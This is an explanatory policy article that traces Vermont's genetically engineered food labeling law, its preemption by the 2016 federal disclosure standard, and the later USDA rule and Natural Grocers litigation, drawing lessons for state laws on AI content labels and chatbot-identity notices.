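# What Genetically Engineered Food Labels Teach About AI Disclosure Laws

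## Disclosure laws, and how federal law can override them

On July 1, 2016, Vermont began to enforce Act 120, which required labels on genetically engineered (GE) food, meaning food made from organisms whose genes were altered in a laboratory. No other US state had such a requirement in force. On July 29, President Barack Obama signed a federal replacement, the National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard, which covered fewer ingredients and let companies make the disclosure through a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The US Department of Agriculture announced on August 1 that the new law barred states from keeping their own GE labeling rules. On August 2, Vermont's attorney general, William Sorrell, announced that the state would stop enforcing Act 120. These dates come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont's *Stipulation of Voluntary Dismissal* (2016), the agreement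 by which four trade associations dropped their lawsuit against the state.

Vermont had little chance to punish anyone under Act 120, which was in effect only during a grace period. Until January 1, 2017, according to the Vermont Attorney General's *GE Food Labeling Rule*, the state would presume that any mislabeled product on a shelf had reached the retailer before July 1, 2016, and the manufacturer would not be liable unless evidence showed otherwise. Even so, the International Dairy Foods Association, one of the four plaintiffs, reported in *Vermont will not enforce food labeling law* that some firms had altered their labels and others had paused shipments to Vermont while the federal bill was pending. Sorrell, a defendant in the lawsuit, also said that many companies had begun to disclose GE ingredients, and he added in a statement published by Vermont Business Magazine that the state's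 law had "spurred the Federal Government into action".

State legislatures have since turned to disclosure laws about artificial intelligence. Some of these laws require a notice on AI-generated images, recordings or text, and others require businesses to tell people when they are talking to a machine. The food episode raises the questions of whether Congress will replace these laws with something weaker and whether the disclosures change what people believe, buy or do. If the disclosures change none of these, the public would lose little from a weaker federal law.

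In November 2025 President Donald Trump called for one federal AI standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", as quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group. Ten months later, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would override state AI laws. The comparison with Vermont's GE labeling law is already part of the policy debate. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) treat GE labeling as the clearest case of a single state provoking Congress into action, and describe the federal food standard as "far weaker" than the law it displaced.

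### Genetically engineered food

The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) defines genetic engineering as a process by which people introduce or change DNA, RNA or proteins in an organism to give it a new trait or alter an existing one. The result is commonly called a GMO, or genetically modified organism. The U.S. Congress' *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016) uses a narrower legal term, "bioengineered", for food that contains genetic material modified in a way that conventional breeding could not produce and that does not occur in nature.

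Two traits account for nearly all commercial GE crops. Herbicide resistance lets a farmer spray a whole field with a weedkiller that would otherwise kill the crop. Insect resistance usually comes from genes of a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, which cause the plant to make a protein that breaks down cells in the target insect's gut. In 2015 farmers grew varieties with one or both traits on about 12 percent of the world's planted cropland, including 83 percent of the land under soybeans and 29 percent of the land under maize. Soybeans and maize supply oils, starches and sweeteners for packaged food, so a rule about GE ingredients affects far more than fresh vegetables.

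The scientific consensus is that the GE foods now on the market are as safe to eat as conventional foods. A National Academies committee examined almost 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence of a difference in risk to human health. *Genetically modified foods and human health* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent link between when countries authorized GE food and their rates of major chronic diseases. *The global scientific consensus on genetically modified crop risk assessments* (Favaratto, Gleim and Smyth, 2026) estimates that there have been 4,485 official assessments across 72 countries, and that none identified a higher risk than that of conventional varieties. This total is weaker evidence than it seems, because it was estimated by counting approvals and would leave out any assessment that ended in refusal.

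Many people wanted labels anyway, some because they did not accept the consensus. *Mandatory or voluntary labeling of genetically modified foods*, a study of the Canadian canola trade, describes a persistent belief that GE food threatens health and the environment. It also notes that people cannot tell whether a food is genetically engineered by eating it, so shoppers who care have to rely on what others disclose. Other reasons for wanting labels have nothing to do with whether the food is safe to eat. A person might object to the way farmers grow herbicide-resistant crops, for instance, and the National Academies committee found that weeds in many places had evolved resistance to glyphosate, the main herbicide involved. The committee concluded that protecting public health did not justify mandatory labels, but it also described labeling as a matter of "value choices that technical assessments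 alone cannot answer".

### Two kinds of AI disclosure

A content label is a notice that AI made or altered a piece of media. For example, a campaign advertisement in which a rival candidate appears to confess to something might carry a notice along the bottom that AI generated the footage. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of seventeen states that passed laws in 2024 restricting AI in political advertising or requiring its disclosure.

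A chatbot-identity disclosure is a notice that a person is talking to a machine. For example, a shop's website might display a sentence above the first chat reply explaining that an automated assistant will answer. Under the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025), a business may not use a chatbot in trade with consumers in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking that a human is answering, unless it gives clear and conspicuous notice. The California Legislature's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) similarly requires operators of companion chatbots, which people talk to for company, to give notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human.

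Both chatbot rules apply only when people are likely to mistake the chatbot for a person, so neither state requires a notice on an obviously automated menu. Act 120 had no such condition, and companies had to label a covered food whatever shoppers already believed about it. Content labels, the other kind of AI disclosure, have to stay with files that other people may copy, crop and repost, whereas a chatbot notice only has to appear in the conversation it concerns.

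### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes two kinds. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. It is implied when courts infer it from the structure and purpose of the federal law, for example because federal rules already cover the whole subject, a company could not obey both sets of rules, or the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to achieve.

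The federal food standard expressly preempts state law by forbidding states to keep any disclosure requirement for the foods it covers that is "not identical" to the federal one. A federal statute may also preempt a state AI law that it does not mention. The Supreme Court has held that a statute's preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption beyond the clause's terms. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare, but as Adkins and colleagues note, the Supreme Court has invoked that presumption inconsistently.

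How much power states lose depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that states may exceed. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law organization, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states adopt stricter water pollution standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones. A ceiling is a maximum, so states may not adopt stricter rules.

For example, suppose Congress requires every business with a customer-service chatbot to tell customers once, at the start of each conversation, that they are talking to a machine. Suppose also that Oregon already requires that notice and a reminder every ten minutes, while Idaho has no rule.

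- If the federal rule is a floor, a business must give the opening notice in Idaho, and in Oregon it must give the opening notice and the reminders, because the stricter state rule survives.
- If the federal rule is a ceiling, the business gives one notice in both states, and Oregon can no longer penalize it for leaving out the reminders.

The federal duty has the same wording under the floor and the ceiling, and only the preemption clause differs. People in Idaho gain the same protection under both, but people in Oregon keep their reminders only under the floor.

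Congress can override state AI disclosure laws without replacing them with a weaker rule. If it required a reminder every five minutes and barred states from requiring more, Oregon would lose its power to set a stricter rule, but its residents would still get more notices than before. The federal law that displaced Vermont's food labeling law, however, was weaker. Congress also has limited room to displace state law without putting anything in its place. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that Congress has typically supplied a substantive federal rule when it preempted state law, and that under Supreme Court precedent it may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there.

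The usual argument for a ceiling is that without one, a national company must meet a patchwork of differing state rules at the same time. Shortly before Act 120 took effect, the National Law Review's *“GMO” Labeling Food Fight* described manufacturers as having to choose between changing the labels on all their nationally distributed products to satisfy one small state and switching to ingredients that needed no label. Manufacturers expected either option to raise costs, which they would pass on to shoppers. Companies that want uniform rules need a ceiling, because a floor leaves every state free to add its own requirements.

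Observers disagree about whether AI companies face a comparable patchwork of state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced across 37 states in 2026 and warns of an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape", though companies have to comply only with the bills that become law. Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing in September 2025, judged that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not materialized. They also argue that differences between state laws have seldom been enough on their own to justify preemption, and that the industry must also form a truly national market in which the savings from uniform rules outweigh the benefits of local choice. Opponents of preemption add that a federal ceiling on state rules stops states from trying different policies, and that citizens can hold a state legislature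 to account more easily than Congress.

### Three aims of disclosure

Legislators require disclosures for different reasons, and what counts as success depends on the reason. Some disclosures are meant to inform a choice. A "free range" label on an egg carton tells buyers how the hens were kept, and buyers who do not care can ignore it. Others are meant to warn of a danger, like the notice on a cigarette packet. Still others are meant to prevent deception, as when a newspaper prints "advertisement" above a paid article so that readers do not mistake it for its reporters' work.

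These aims call for different evidence. If sales of a food stay flat after a label appears, a warning has probably failed, but a label meant to inform a choice may still have helped the minority who wanted to know. A notice against deception should be judged by whether people correctly understand what they are seeing or hearing, not by sales. If a voter learns that AI made an advertisement and still votes as planned, the notice has served its purpose.

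GE labels served mainly to inform consumers' choices. The evidence on safety gave little support for a warning, and in the federal standard, the U.S. Congress barred regulators from treating a bioengineered food that has passed federal review as safer or less safe than its counterpart solely because it is bioengineered. Vermont also described labels as a source of information. After federal law overrode the state's Act 120, the Vermont Attorney General promised to press for federal rules that gave consumers the same access to information "in plain English". But people can misread a label meant only to inform, and many critics of Act 120 believed that prominent labels would confuse shoppers, who could take a plain statement about ingredients for a hazard notice.

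The main stated purpose of AI disclosure laws is to prevent deception. In Maine, omitting a chatbot notice violates the Unfair Trade Practices Act, which also covers other ways of misleading customers. California's law also addresses danger, since the section that requires the notice makes operators maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. A label on a political advertisement can both correct a false impression and inform voters who would think less of a campaign for using AI at all.

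A law's stated aim may affect its chances of survival. When the Trump administration moved against state AI laws, the White House said it would not target those that seek to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report. A rule against passing off a chatbot as a person easily fits that description. But this assurance does not bind Congress, and Vermont's GE labeling law did not survive even though the attorney general had issued its detailed requirements as Consumer Protection Rule 121.

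## How Vermont's law led Congress to act

Campaigners for labels on GE food first tried ballot measures in larger states, but lost in California in 2012 and Washington in 2013. Food Safety News' *Next GMO Battleground Could Be New York State* (2014) reported that the Grocery Manufacturers Association, a trade group for packaged-food companies, and its allies spent more than $70 million to defeat the two measures. Organic, supplement and alternative-medicine businesses spent about a third as much in support. Voters in Colorado and Oregon later rejected labeling measures too.

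Connecticut and Maine passed labeling laws that would take effect only if other states joined them, so neither would have to defend its law alone. Connecticut's law, passed in June 2013, required four other states to adopt similar laws, including at least one that bordered Connecticut. The northeastern states that joined also needed a combined population of more than 20 million, according to Craig's *Labeling Genetically-Engineered Foods* (2017). The region's small states could not reach that total without a large one such as New York. Maine's January 2014 law required four contiguous states to pass labeling laws and would expire in 2018 if they had not, according to *Few threads at present in 'patchwork' of state GMO label laws*, an article from the nonprofit news service FERN.

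### What Act 120 required

Vermont's legislators attached no such condition. The state House passed the bill 99 to 42 in May 2013, and the Senate passed it 28 to 2 in April 2014. The House accepted the Senate's version a week later, 114 to 30, and Governor Peter Shumlin signed it on May 8. These figures come from Vermont Law School, whose legal clinic represented a group that campaigned for the bill.

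Vermont's law required manufacturers to print "produced with genetic engineering" on packaged food that came wholly or partly from genetically engineered (GE) sources, though they could also write "partially produced" or "may be produced". Retailers had to post the words on the shelf or bin for unpackaged food. The law also banned the word "natural" on GE products. In *Testimony of Vermont Assistant Attorney General Todd Daloz*, Daloz (2015) told a US House subcommittee that companies did not have to identify which ingredients were engineered. They could satisfy the attorney general's rule with print the size of the words "Serving Size" on the nutrition panel, and could add that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees no material difference between GE food and other food.

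The law exempted meat, milk and eggs from animals that were not themselves engineered, even if they ate GE feed. It also exempted alcoholic drinks, restaurant meals, enzymes used in processing, and food with only minimal GE material. A manufacturer could avoid labeling a product by having it certified organic, or by getting a sworn statement from the supplier that the food had not been knowingly engineered and had been kept separate from food that might have been. Craig notes that the penalty was up to $1,000 a day for each product.

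### The industry turns to the courts and Congress

The food industry was already seeking a federal law that would keep labeling voluntary. Common Dreams (2014) described a draft of such a bill that the Grocery Manufacturers Association had prepared by January 2014, four months before Shumlin signed Act 120. By the following month, the association had enlisted 28 other food and farm organizations to help persuade Congress to preempt the states. Representative Mike Pompeo, a Kansas Republican, then proposed a bill that would stop states from requiring labels. Halper reported in *Little Vermont's GMO Law Could Dramatically Change the U.S. Food Industry* that the bill would also have stopped the FDA from requiring them unless the agency found that a specific food was unsafe.

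In June 2014 the association and other trade groups sued Vermont. They later asked the federal district court for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law while the case continued. Chief Judge Christina Reiss refused on April 27, 2015. She found that the label requirement would probably survive the free-speech challenge, though she was more doubtful about the ban on the word "natural".

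Reiss also dismissed most of the claims that existing federal law preempted Act 120. Craig explains that federal food-labeling law could preempt Vermont's requirement only if the FDA had a mandatory rule on the same subject. The FDA had no such rule because since 1992 it had generally not regarded genetic engineering as a material fact about a food. This policy spared companies a federal label but left them exposed to state labeling requirements, so they needed a new act of Congress to preempt those.

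The trade groups appealed, and the federal appeals court heard arguments on October 8, 2015. The court had not ruled when Congress acted the following July, and the groups then withdrew the appeal.

The US House passed Pompeo's bill on July 23, 2015, by 275 votes to 150, with 230 Republicans and 45 Democrats in favor (ProPublica, *House Vote 462*). The bill would have set up a voluntary labeling program and barred states from requiring labels. Daloz had urged the House not to end state labeling before Vermont's law took effect, and objected that the bill would not replace it with a federal requirement.

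Senator Pat Roberts, the Kansas Republican who chaired the Agriculture Committee, led the Senate effort to pass a similar bill. His committee approved it 14 to 6 on March 1, 2016, but World Grain's *GMO labeling* reported that Democrats who voted for it warned that they would not support it on the floor. Roberts needed 60 votes to end debate, but on March 16 he got 48, with 49 against.

As a concession, he had offered to have the Department of Agriculture require labels if too few companies voluntarily disclosed GE ingredients within three years. Most Democrats wanted more, according to the Associated Press' *Senate effort to block food labeling of modified food stalls* (2016). Debbie Stabenow of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that GE foods were safe but said consumers had "the right to know" about them.

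### How a small state affected the national market

Vermont had only 626,000 residents, about 0.2 percent of the US population, but its law mattered to national companies because they could not easily control which packages reached the state. National Geographic pointed out that an unlabeled product meant for New York could end up on a Vermont shelf and expose its maker to fines.

The labeling cost per package also depends on how many packages share the total cost. Suppose a company sells 10 million boxes of cereal a year, 20,000 of them in Vermont, and a separate run of labels costs $10,000.

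- If the company relabels only the Vermont boxes and charges the cost to them, each box costs 50 cents more ($10,000 divided by 20,000).
- If it relabels every box for the same $10,000, each box costs a tenth of a cent more ($10,000 divided by 10 million).

The company spends $10,000 either way, and it could spread the cost of the Vermont labels over all its customers. But the example leaves out the cost of storing and shipping the Vermont boxes separately, which the company would have to do for every product it sold there. It also leaves out fines for mistakes. At $1,000 a day, ten days of fines on one product would cost as much as the labels.

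Food companies also feared that labeling every box would scare shoppers away, MPR News reported in *How little Vermont got big food companies to label GMOs* (2016). If the cereal company earns 50 cents on each box, losing 0.2 percent of its national sales would cost it another $10,000. Companies therefore had reason to fight the law even though they sold little in Vermont.

In January 2016, Campbell Soup became the first large company to break with the industry and support mandatory federal labels. It promised to label its own products if no national standard arrived in a "reasonable amount of time", according to domain-b's *General Mills to start labeling food products with GMO ingredients* (2016).

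Other companies followed after the Senate vote failed. Two days after the vote, Jeff Harmening of General Mills wrote, "We can't label our products for only one state", and said doing so would significantly raise costs for consumers. General Mills would use Vermont's wording nationwide. Mars also announced nationwide labels, but said it firmly believed GE ingredients were safe. Kellogg did the same while continuing to urge Congress to pass a uniform federal rule. The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Big food companies to label GMO products* also lists ConAgra. Vermont's label was becoming a national one even though Congress had not acted.

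### The Roberts-Stabenow compromise

After the vote failed, companies would have to meet Vermont's requirements from July 1 unless Congress acted. Agri-Pulse (2016), a farm-policy news service, suggested that the General Mills announcement could add to the pressure on senators to reach a deal.

Roberts and Stabenow announced a compromise on June 23, eight days before Vermont's law took effect. It preempted state labeling laws, as Roberts wanted, and made disclosure mandatory, as Stabenow wanted, although companies could choose between text, a symbol and an electronic link.

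The Senate put the agreement into S. 764, which had begun as an unrelated bill to renew the National Sea Grant College Program. On July 6 senators voted 65 to 32 to limit debate, as Biofortified's *Senate passes GMO labeling compromise bill* (2016) reported. They passed the bill 63 to 30 the next day. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, complained in the Congressional Record (2016) that the bill had received no committee hearing and that senators had no chance to amend it.

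The House passed the mandatory disclosure bill on July 14 by 306 votes to 117, hours before a seven-week recess. According to Arnold & Porter's *Vermont GMO Labeling Law Preempted, Only Two Weeks After Going Into Effect* (2016), 81 Democrats and 36 Republicans voted against it. In 2015, 138 Democrats and 12 Republicans had voted against voluntary labels. Making disclosure mandatory therefore reduced Democratic opposition far more than it increased Republican opposition.

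Food manufacturers and retailers welcomed the agreement. The president of the Grocery Manufacturers Association said that it would prevent a "patchwork of confusing and costly state labeling laws", as quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Bipartisan Senate GMO labeling agreement under attack from activists*. The coalition that the association had started in 2014 now had about 800 member organizations, according to the California Grocers Association's *Senators Reach GMO Labeling Deal*. The Congressional Research Service's *Labeling Genetically Engineered Foods* (2016) reported that some supporters still thought mandatory disclosure implied a danger that the science did not support, and would have preferred voluntary labels.

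Supporters also pointed to the number of products the bill would cover. The Department of Agriculture said it would cover thousands more than Vermont's law, according to Arent Fox's *House Passes Bipartisan GMO Disclosure Bill, Sends to President for Signature*. For instance, Vermont's rule left out all foods under the federal meat and poultry inspection laws, whereas the federal bill included some of them if meat was not the main ingredient. A law that covers more products can still cover fewer ingredients, though.

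The compromise split the groups that had campaigned for labels. The Organic Trade Association, which represents organic food companies, supported it, partly because the bill let certified organic products carry claims such as "non-GMO" without further proof. The association also told its members in a letter that another attempt at a national compromise had become "inevitable" as Vermont's deadline approached, and that organic farming had come under growing attack in Congress during the negotiations (Organic Trade Association, 2016).

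Many of its former allies were angry. Consumers Union (2016), the advocacy arm of Consumer Reports, called the deal "unacceptable" because it would replace clear labels on packages with an ineffective national standard. The journalist Gillam reported that nearly 70 organizations signed a letter against the bill. KQED reported that Wenonah Hauter of Food and Water Watch, an environmental group, called it "a slap in the face" for activists. Vermont's senators also opposed it.

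Opponents of the bill objected to the disclosure itself as well as the loss of state power. Poor, rural and elderly shoppers were less likely to have a smartphone or a good connection for scanning a code, and the bill set no penalty for companies that failed to disclose. The FDA also warned that the definition of bioengineered food was narrow and would be hard to apply.

### Did Vermont force Congress to act?

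Halper reported in May 2014 that some advocates wanted a patchwork of state laws as part of a strategy to bring about a federal one. They argued that once a few states required labels, food companies and the FDA would have to negotiate a national standard. Colin O'Neil of the Center for Food Safety, which had petitioned the FDA for labels, predicted that as many as five states could have mandatory laws by the end of the year. He doubted that a patchwork would last much longer "before the feds step in". Other activists thought this plan was risky, and an excerpt in Genetic Literacy Project's *GMO labeling goes to Washington* quotes one who warned against any federal compromise that would preempt state laws with "real teeth".

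The federal government did step in, but the patchwork of state laws never developed. No state passed a labeling law after Vermont, and FERN reported that the number of labeling bills in state legislatures fell from 101 in 2015 to 31 in 2016. Eleven of the 31 were left over from the year before and had little chance of passing. The state laws were also less contradictory than the industry suggested. According to the Environmental Working Group, which supported labels, the phrase "produced with genetic engineering" would have satisfied the laws of Vermont, Connecticut and Maine, as well as bills in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island. The Grocery Manufacturers Association replied that several states had laws that would take effect once a trigger was met, and that more legislatures were trying to pass them.

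The Congressional Research Service's *The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* reports that the government later estimated the federal standard's benefits at $190 million to $565 million a year, mostly from sparing companies the cost of complying with differing state laws. Those savings are uncertain because only one state law was in force when Congress acted.

Congress also had other reasons to act. The industry was already lobbying for preemption before Vermont passed its law, and Craig cites a report that food and biotechnology companies spent about $100 million in 2015 alone fighting state labeling requirements. Public opinion, by contrast, favored mandatory disclosure. MPR News cited a 2015 poll in which two-thirds of Americans supported labels.

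It is therefore too strong to say that Vermont forced Congress to act. Congress could have left Act 120 in place, and several of the largest companies had already decided to comply with it nationwide. The House had also voted to preempt state laws almost a year before the deadline. But Vermont's law helps explain why the Senate acted in the summer of 2016 and why the industry accepted mandatory disclosure. A stalemate in Washington had done companies little harm while no state required labels. Once Vermont's rules applied on July 1, companies would have to follow them unless Congress acted, and the industry preferred a federal law that allowed QR codes.

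Six conditions made the override possible:

1. **Goods made for one national market.** Companies found it hard to keep a separate version of each package for Vermont, so a rule in one small state affected what they sold everywhere.
2. **A fixed deadline.** Opponents of Vermont's law had until July 1, 2016, to replace it before it took effect, and the courts had declined to suspend it.
3. **More states that seemed about to follow.** Connecticut and Maine had laws waiting for a trigger. The threat was fading by 2016, but the industry could still cite it.
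4. **A united industry.** Farm groups, manufacturers and retailers all wanted preemption. Campbell disagreed with other companies about mandatory labels, but it also wanted a federal standard.
5. **A compromise that some advocates accepted.** The Organic Trade Association's support meant that labeling groups no longer opposed the bill as a bloc.
6. **Enough votes.** Roberts had 48 of the 60 votes he needed when labels were voluntary. He and Stabenow had 65 once disclosure was mandatory.

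## What the federal food standard kept and what it dropped

The compromise that Congress passed in July 2016 kept the central requirement of Vermont's Act 120, that companies tell shoppers when food is genetically engineered (GE). Most of the details changed. Congress also left several difficult choices to the Department of Agriculture, which made them in a rule in December 2018. The Ninth Circuit's *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025), a federal appeals court decision about that rule, and Haynes Boone's *USDA's Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (2025), a law firm's guide for food companies, describe a standard that differed from Act 120 on these points:

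| | Act 120 | Federal food standard under the 2018 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Required words | "Produced with genetic engineering", or a version with "partially" or "may be" | "Bioengineered food" or "Contains a bioengineered food ingredient" |
| Foods covered | Food that came wholly or partly from GE sources | Food that contains modified genetic material |
| Refined ingredients | Covered | Exempt if the modified material is undetectable |
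| Small amounts | Exempt if the GE material was minimal | Exempt up to 5 percent of each ingredient, if the presence is accidental or technically unavoidable |
| Form | Printed words on the package, shelf or bin | Printed words, a symbol, a scannable code or a text-message number, as the manufacturer chooses |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to $1,000 a day for each product | Audits of company records, with no power to recall food |

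### Which foods need a disclosure

Act 120 based labeling on a food's source, so a manufacturer that used GE crops had to label the product even if refining had removed the altered genes. The federal statute applies to food that "contains genetic material" modified in a laboratory. The same product therefore needs a disclosure only if some of that material remains.

This difference matters most for refined ingredients. Sugar factories remove nearly all of the beet's DNA when they purify its juice. A shopper who objects to how farmers grow herbicide-resistant crops has as much reason to avoid the sugar as the beet, but one who objects only to eating altered genes may not mind the sugar. Act 120 served both shoppers, while a standard based on content mainly serves the second.

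Refined ingredients are also a large part of the GE food supply. The Center for Food Safety, which represented the plaintiffs in *Natural Grocers*, estimates in *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026) that highly processed foods such as sodas and cooking oils make up about 70 percent of GE ingredients. This figure does not show how many products went undisclosed, because a product made with refined oil may contain another ingredient that requires disclosure.

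The 5 percent allowance is for accidents, such as pollen drifting from a neighbor's field or residue left in a machine. If 3 percent of a miller's conventional cornmeal turns out to be GE because of a neighboring crop, the bag needs no disclosure, but it would need one if the miller had deliberately blended in the same amount. The department rejected a proposal to extend the allowance to intentional use.

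Vermont's law and the federal law both exempted restaurant meals, as well as meat, milk and eggs from animals that had merely eaten GE feed. Congress also exempted very small food manufacturers. But the National Law Review's *Forget About Vermont!* explains that federal law covers some foods made only partly of meat. A pepperoni pizza made mostly of flour could therefore need a disclosure that Vermont would not have required.

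### Words, symbols and codes

The Vermont Attorney General's *Consumer Protection Rule 121* (2016) defined a clear and conspicuous disclosure as one that shoppers would readily notice and understand. Act 120 put the information in printed words on the package, so shoppers could get it by looking. The federal standard changed both the terms and where shoppers might find the information.

Congress had let the department choose a term similar to "bioengineered" for the disclosure. The department acknowledged that "genetically engineered" and "GMO" were more familiar, but it required "bioengineered" in every disclosure. Companies may add "GMO" but may not use it instead. The department noted that Congress had used the word, and argued that a single term would limit confusion and that broader terms might "muddy the scope of disclosure". It proposed outreach and education for shoppers unfamiliar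 with the term.

A company that chose a scannable code had to print "Scan here for more food information" beside it. Those words do not mention genetic engineering, so a shopper who did not scan the code would not learn from the package that the food was bioengineered. The package also had to carry a telephone number that gave the disclosure at any hour, so shoppers could get it without a smartphone. Someone comparing eight breakfast cereals might still have to scan or call eight times, whereas in Vermont that person could have read the labels. Like the embedded markers that some AI laws require in image files, a code helps only people who have the right tool and think to use it.

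### The 2017 study of electronic disclosure

Congress anticipated that codes might not work well, so it ordered the department to study technological obstacles that could keep consumers from reaching the disclosure. If the study showed that consumers lacked sufficient access while shopping, the department had to provide "additional and comparable options", according to *Natural Grocers v. Vilsack* (2022), a ruling by a federal district court in California.

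Deloitte Consulting conducted the study in 2017. After reviewing it and the public comments on it, the Secretary of Agriculture concluded that electronic disclosure would not give consumers sufficient access "under ordinary shopping conditions at this time". The Ninth Circuit later said the record supported that conclusion well. The Center for Food Safety reports that it had to sue to get the study completed, and that the results showed that the codes failed to inform many segments of the public.

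The department then had to decide what "additional and comparable options" meant. It gave manufacturers a fourth choice, a printed instruction to send a text message for "bioengineered food information". This was more informative than the instruction to scan because it named the subject. But the department also let companies keep using codes unchanged, since the statute listed electronic links as one of the permitted forms. The text-message option therefore helped a shopper who could not use the code on a package only if the manufacturer had chosen to offer it.

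### Penalties and lawsuits

Companies that sold food in Vermont worried about private lawsuits as well as the state's daily fines. In 2015 the Washington Legal Foundation urged the attorney general to revise the draft regulations. It warned of class actions in which each shopper could recover up to four times the purchase price, according to its *Consumer Protection Rule 121*. It argued that a manufacturer could be sued even over food it had intended for another state, if a retailer had brought that food into Vermont. Act 120 was in force too briefly for anyone to learn how courts would treat these claims.

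The federal statute makes it illegal to "knowingly fail" to make a required disclosure, but sets no fine. The department can require companies to keep records and can audit them, but it cannot recall a food because the disclosure is missing. The statute preserves remedies under other state or federal laws, so a company may still face lawsuits over its labels, but the statute itself deters violations much less than Act 120 did.

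### Why the preemption clause is a ceiling

One of the statute's two preemption clauses bars state requirements that are "not identical" to the federal standard. This clause makes the standard a ceiling because it rules out stricter state rules as well as weaker ones. Vermont could not, for example, require printed words on every bioengineered product, because federal law lets manufacturers choose another form of disclosure. Under this clause, the state could at most copy the federal requirement.

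The other clause, as quoted in FindLaw's *7 U.S.C. § 1639i*, stops states from making companies label food or seeds as genetically engineered, and it expressly includes food served in restaurants. Federal law thus exempts restaurants from disclosure and also prevents states from requiring it on their menus. The clause covers seeds even though the federal standard applies only to human food.

The federal standard may leave another gap between what it requires and what it forbids states to require. Its disclosure rules apply to "bioengineered" food, which the statute ties to particular laboratory techniques, while the broader preemption clause applies to "genetically engineered" food. During the rulemaking, a commenter worried that food made by newer methods such as gene editing might fall outside the federal definition and so be open to state regulation. The department replied that the preemption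 provisions "extend beyond bioengineering labeling". It did not decide which newer methods the definition covered, but neither federal nor state law could end up requiring disclosure for food outside that definition.

The ban on state labels also applied immediately, whereas the federal requirement could not take effect until the department issued its rule. Congress allowed two years for that rule, and the department took almost five months longer. Compliance became fully mandatory on January 1, 2022, nearly five and a half years after states lost the power to require labels.

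### How the department narrowed the standard

Congress did not decide whether sugar and oil from GE crops counted as bioengineered. During the rulemaking, the trade magazine Food Safety pointed out that such products contain no detectable genetic material, so the department had a major choice to make about how to read the word "contains".

In May 2018 the department asked for comments on two readings of the law. Under the narrower one, a refined product counts as containing no modified genetic material if common tests cannot find any. The broader one covers every food made from bioengineered crops, including refined products. The department received about 14,000 comments on its proposed rule and adopted a modified form of the narrower reading.

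A company could use records to show that its food had no detectable modified material in one of three ways:

- The food came from a crop or other source that was not bioengineered.
- The company had validated its refining process, by showing that the process made the modified material undetectable.
- A suitable test had found no modified material in the food.

Once a company had validated a process, it was exempt from testing later batches as long as it made no significant changes to the process. The rule did not clearly require the company to test again, even if laboratories developed more sensitive tests.

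The department said this exemption followed from the statute's plain language. Congress had also authorized the department to set the amount of a bioengineered substance that would make a food subject to disclosure, but the department did not rely on that power to justify the exemption. This omission became important when opponents challenged the rule in court.

### *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*

In July 2020, the grocery chain Natural Grocers, other retailers, and several advocacy groups sued the department. They challenged the exemption for refined foods, the required word "bioengineered", and the use of codes and text messages. The American Farm Bureau Federation and two sugar-beet industry groups joined the case on the department's side.

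The district court upheld the exemption and the word in September 2022, but found the code and text-message provisions unlawful. It left those provisions in force while the department rewrote them, to avoid disrupting the food industry and shoppers' access to disclosures. The plaintiffs appealed, and a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled unanimously on October 31, 2025.

**Refined foods.** The panel held that the department had confused whether a substance is present with whether a particular test can find it. Every test has a limit of detection, below which it misses material that is there. The department acknowledged in its rule that some tests might not be sensitive enough, but did not say how sensitive a test had to be. A food with modified genetic material in it therefore "contains" that material under the statute, even if a company's test cannot find it.

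The department argued in court that it could have created the same exemption through its power to set amounts. The judges rejected this defense because a court may uphold an agency's discretionary choice only for the reasons the agency gave at the time. But they agreed that the department could use that power in a new rule. They also rejected the plaintiffs' argument that every highly processed food made from bioengineered ingredients must carry a disclosure.

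Suppose a test can detect modified DNA down to one part per million, and a bottle of oil contains half a part per million. The oil was exempt under the 2018 rule because its modified DNA was undetectable. Under the court's reading of the statute, the oil is bioengineered. If the department sets a threshold of one part per million, the oil becomes exempt again. Patel and Luo likewise conclude in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* that a revised rule could produce results similar to the old one, although the department would have to justify the threshold with evidence.

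The panel upheld the department's choice of the word "bioengineered." Some members of the Center for Food Safety had said the word was unclear to them, but the judges held that the department could reasonably prefer the term Congress had used, since "GMO" and "genetically engineered" might cover more techniques. The court was deciding whether the choice was reasonable, so the ruling is not evidence that shoppers understand the word.

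**Codes and text messages.** The district court had concluded that the department needed to fix the code option, for instance by adding text-message instructions to packages with codes, and had no authority to offer text messages as a separate alternative. The department did not appeal the finding that these provisions were unlawful, so the Ninth Circuit decided only whether they could stay in force while the department wrote new ones. It held that they could not, because keeping an inadequate form of disclosure would prolong the problem the department had identified. But tens of thousands of products already carried digital links by 2018, so the panel told the district court to set a future end date that would give companies time to change their packages.

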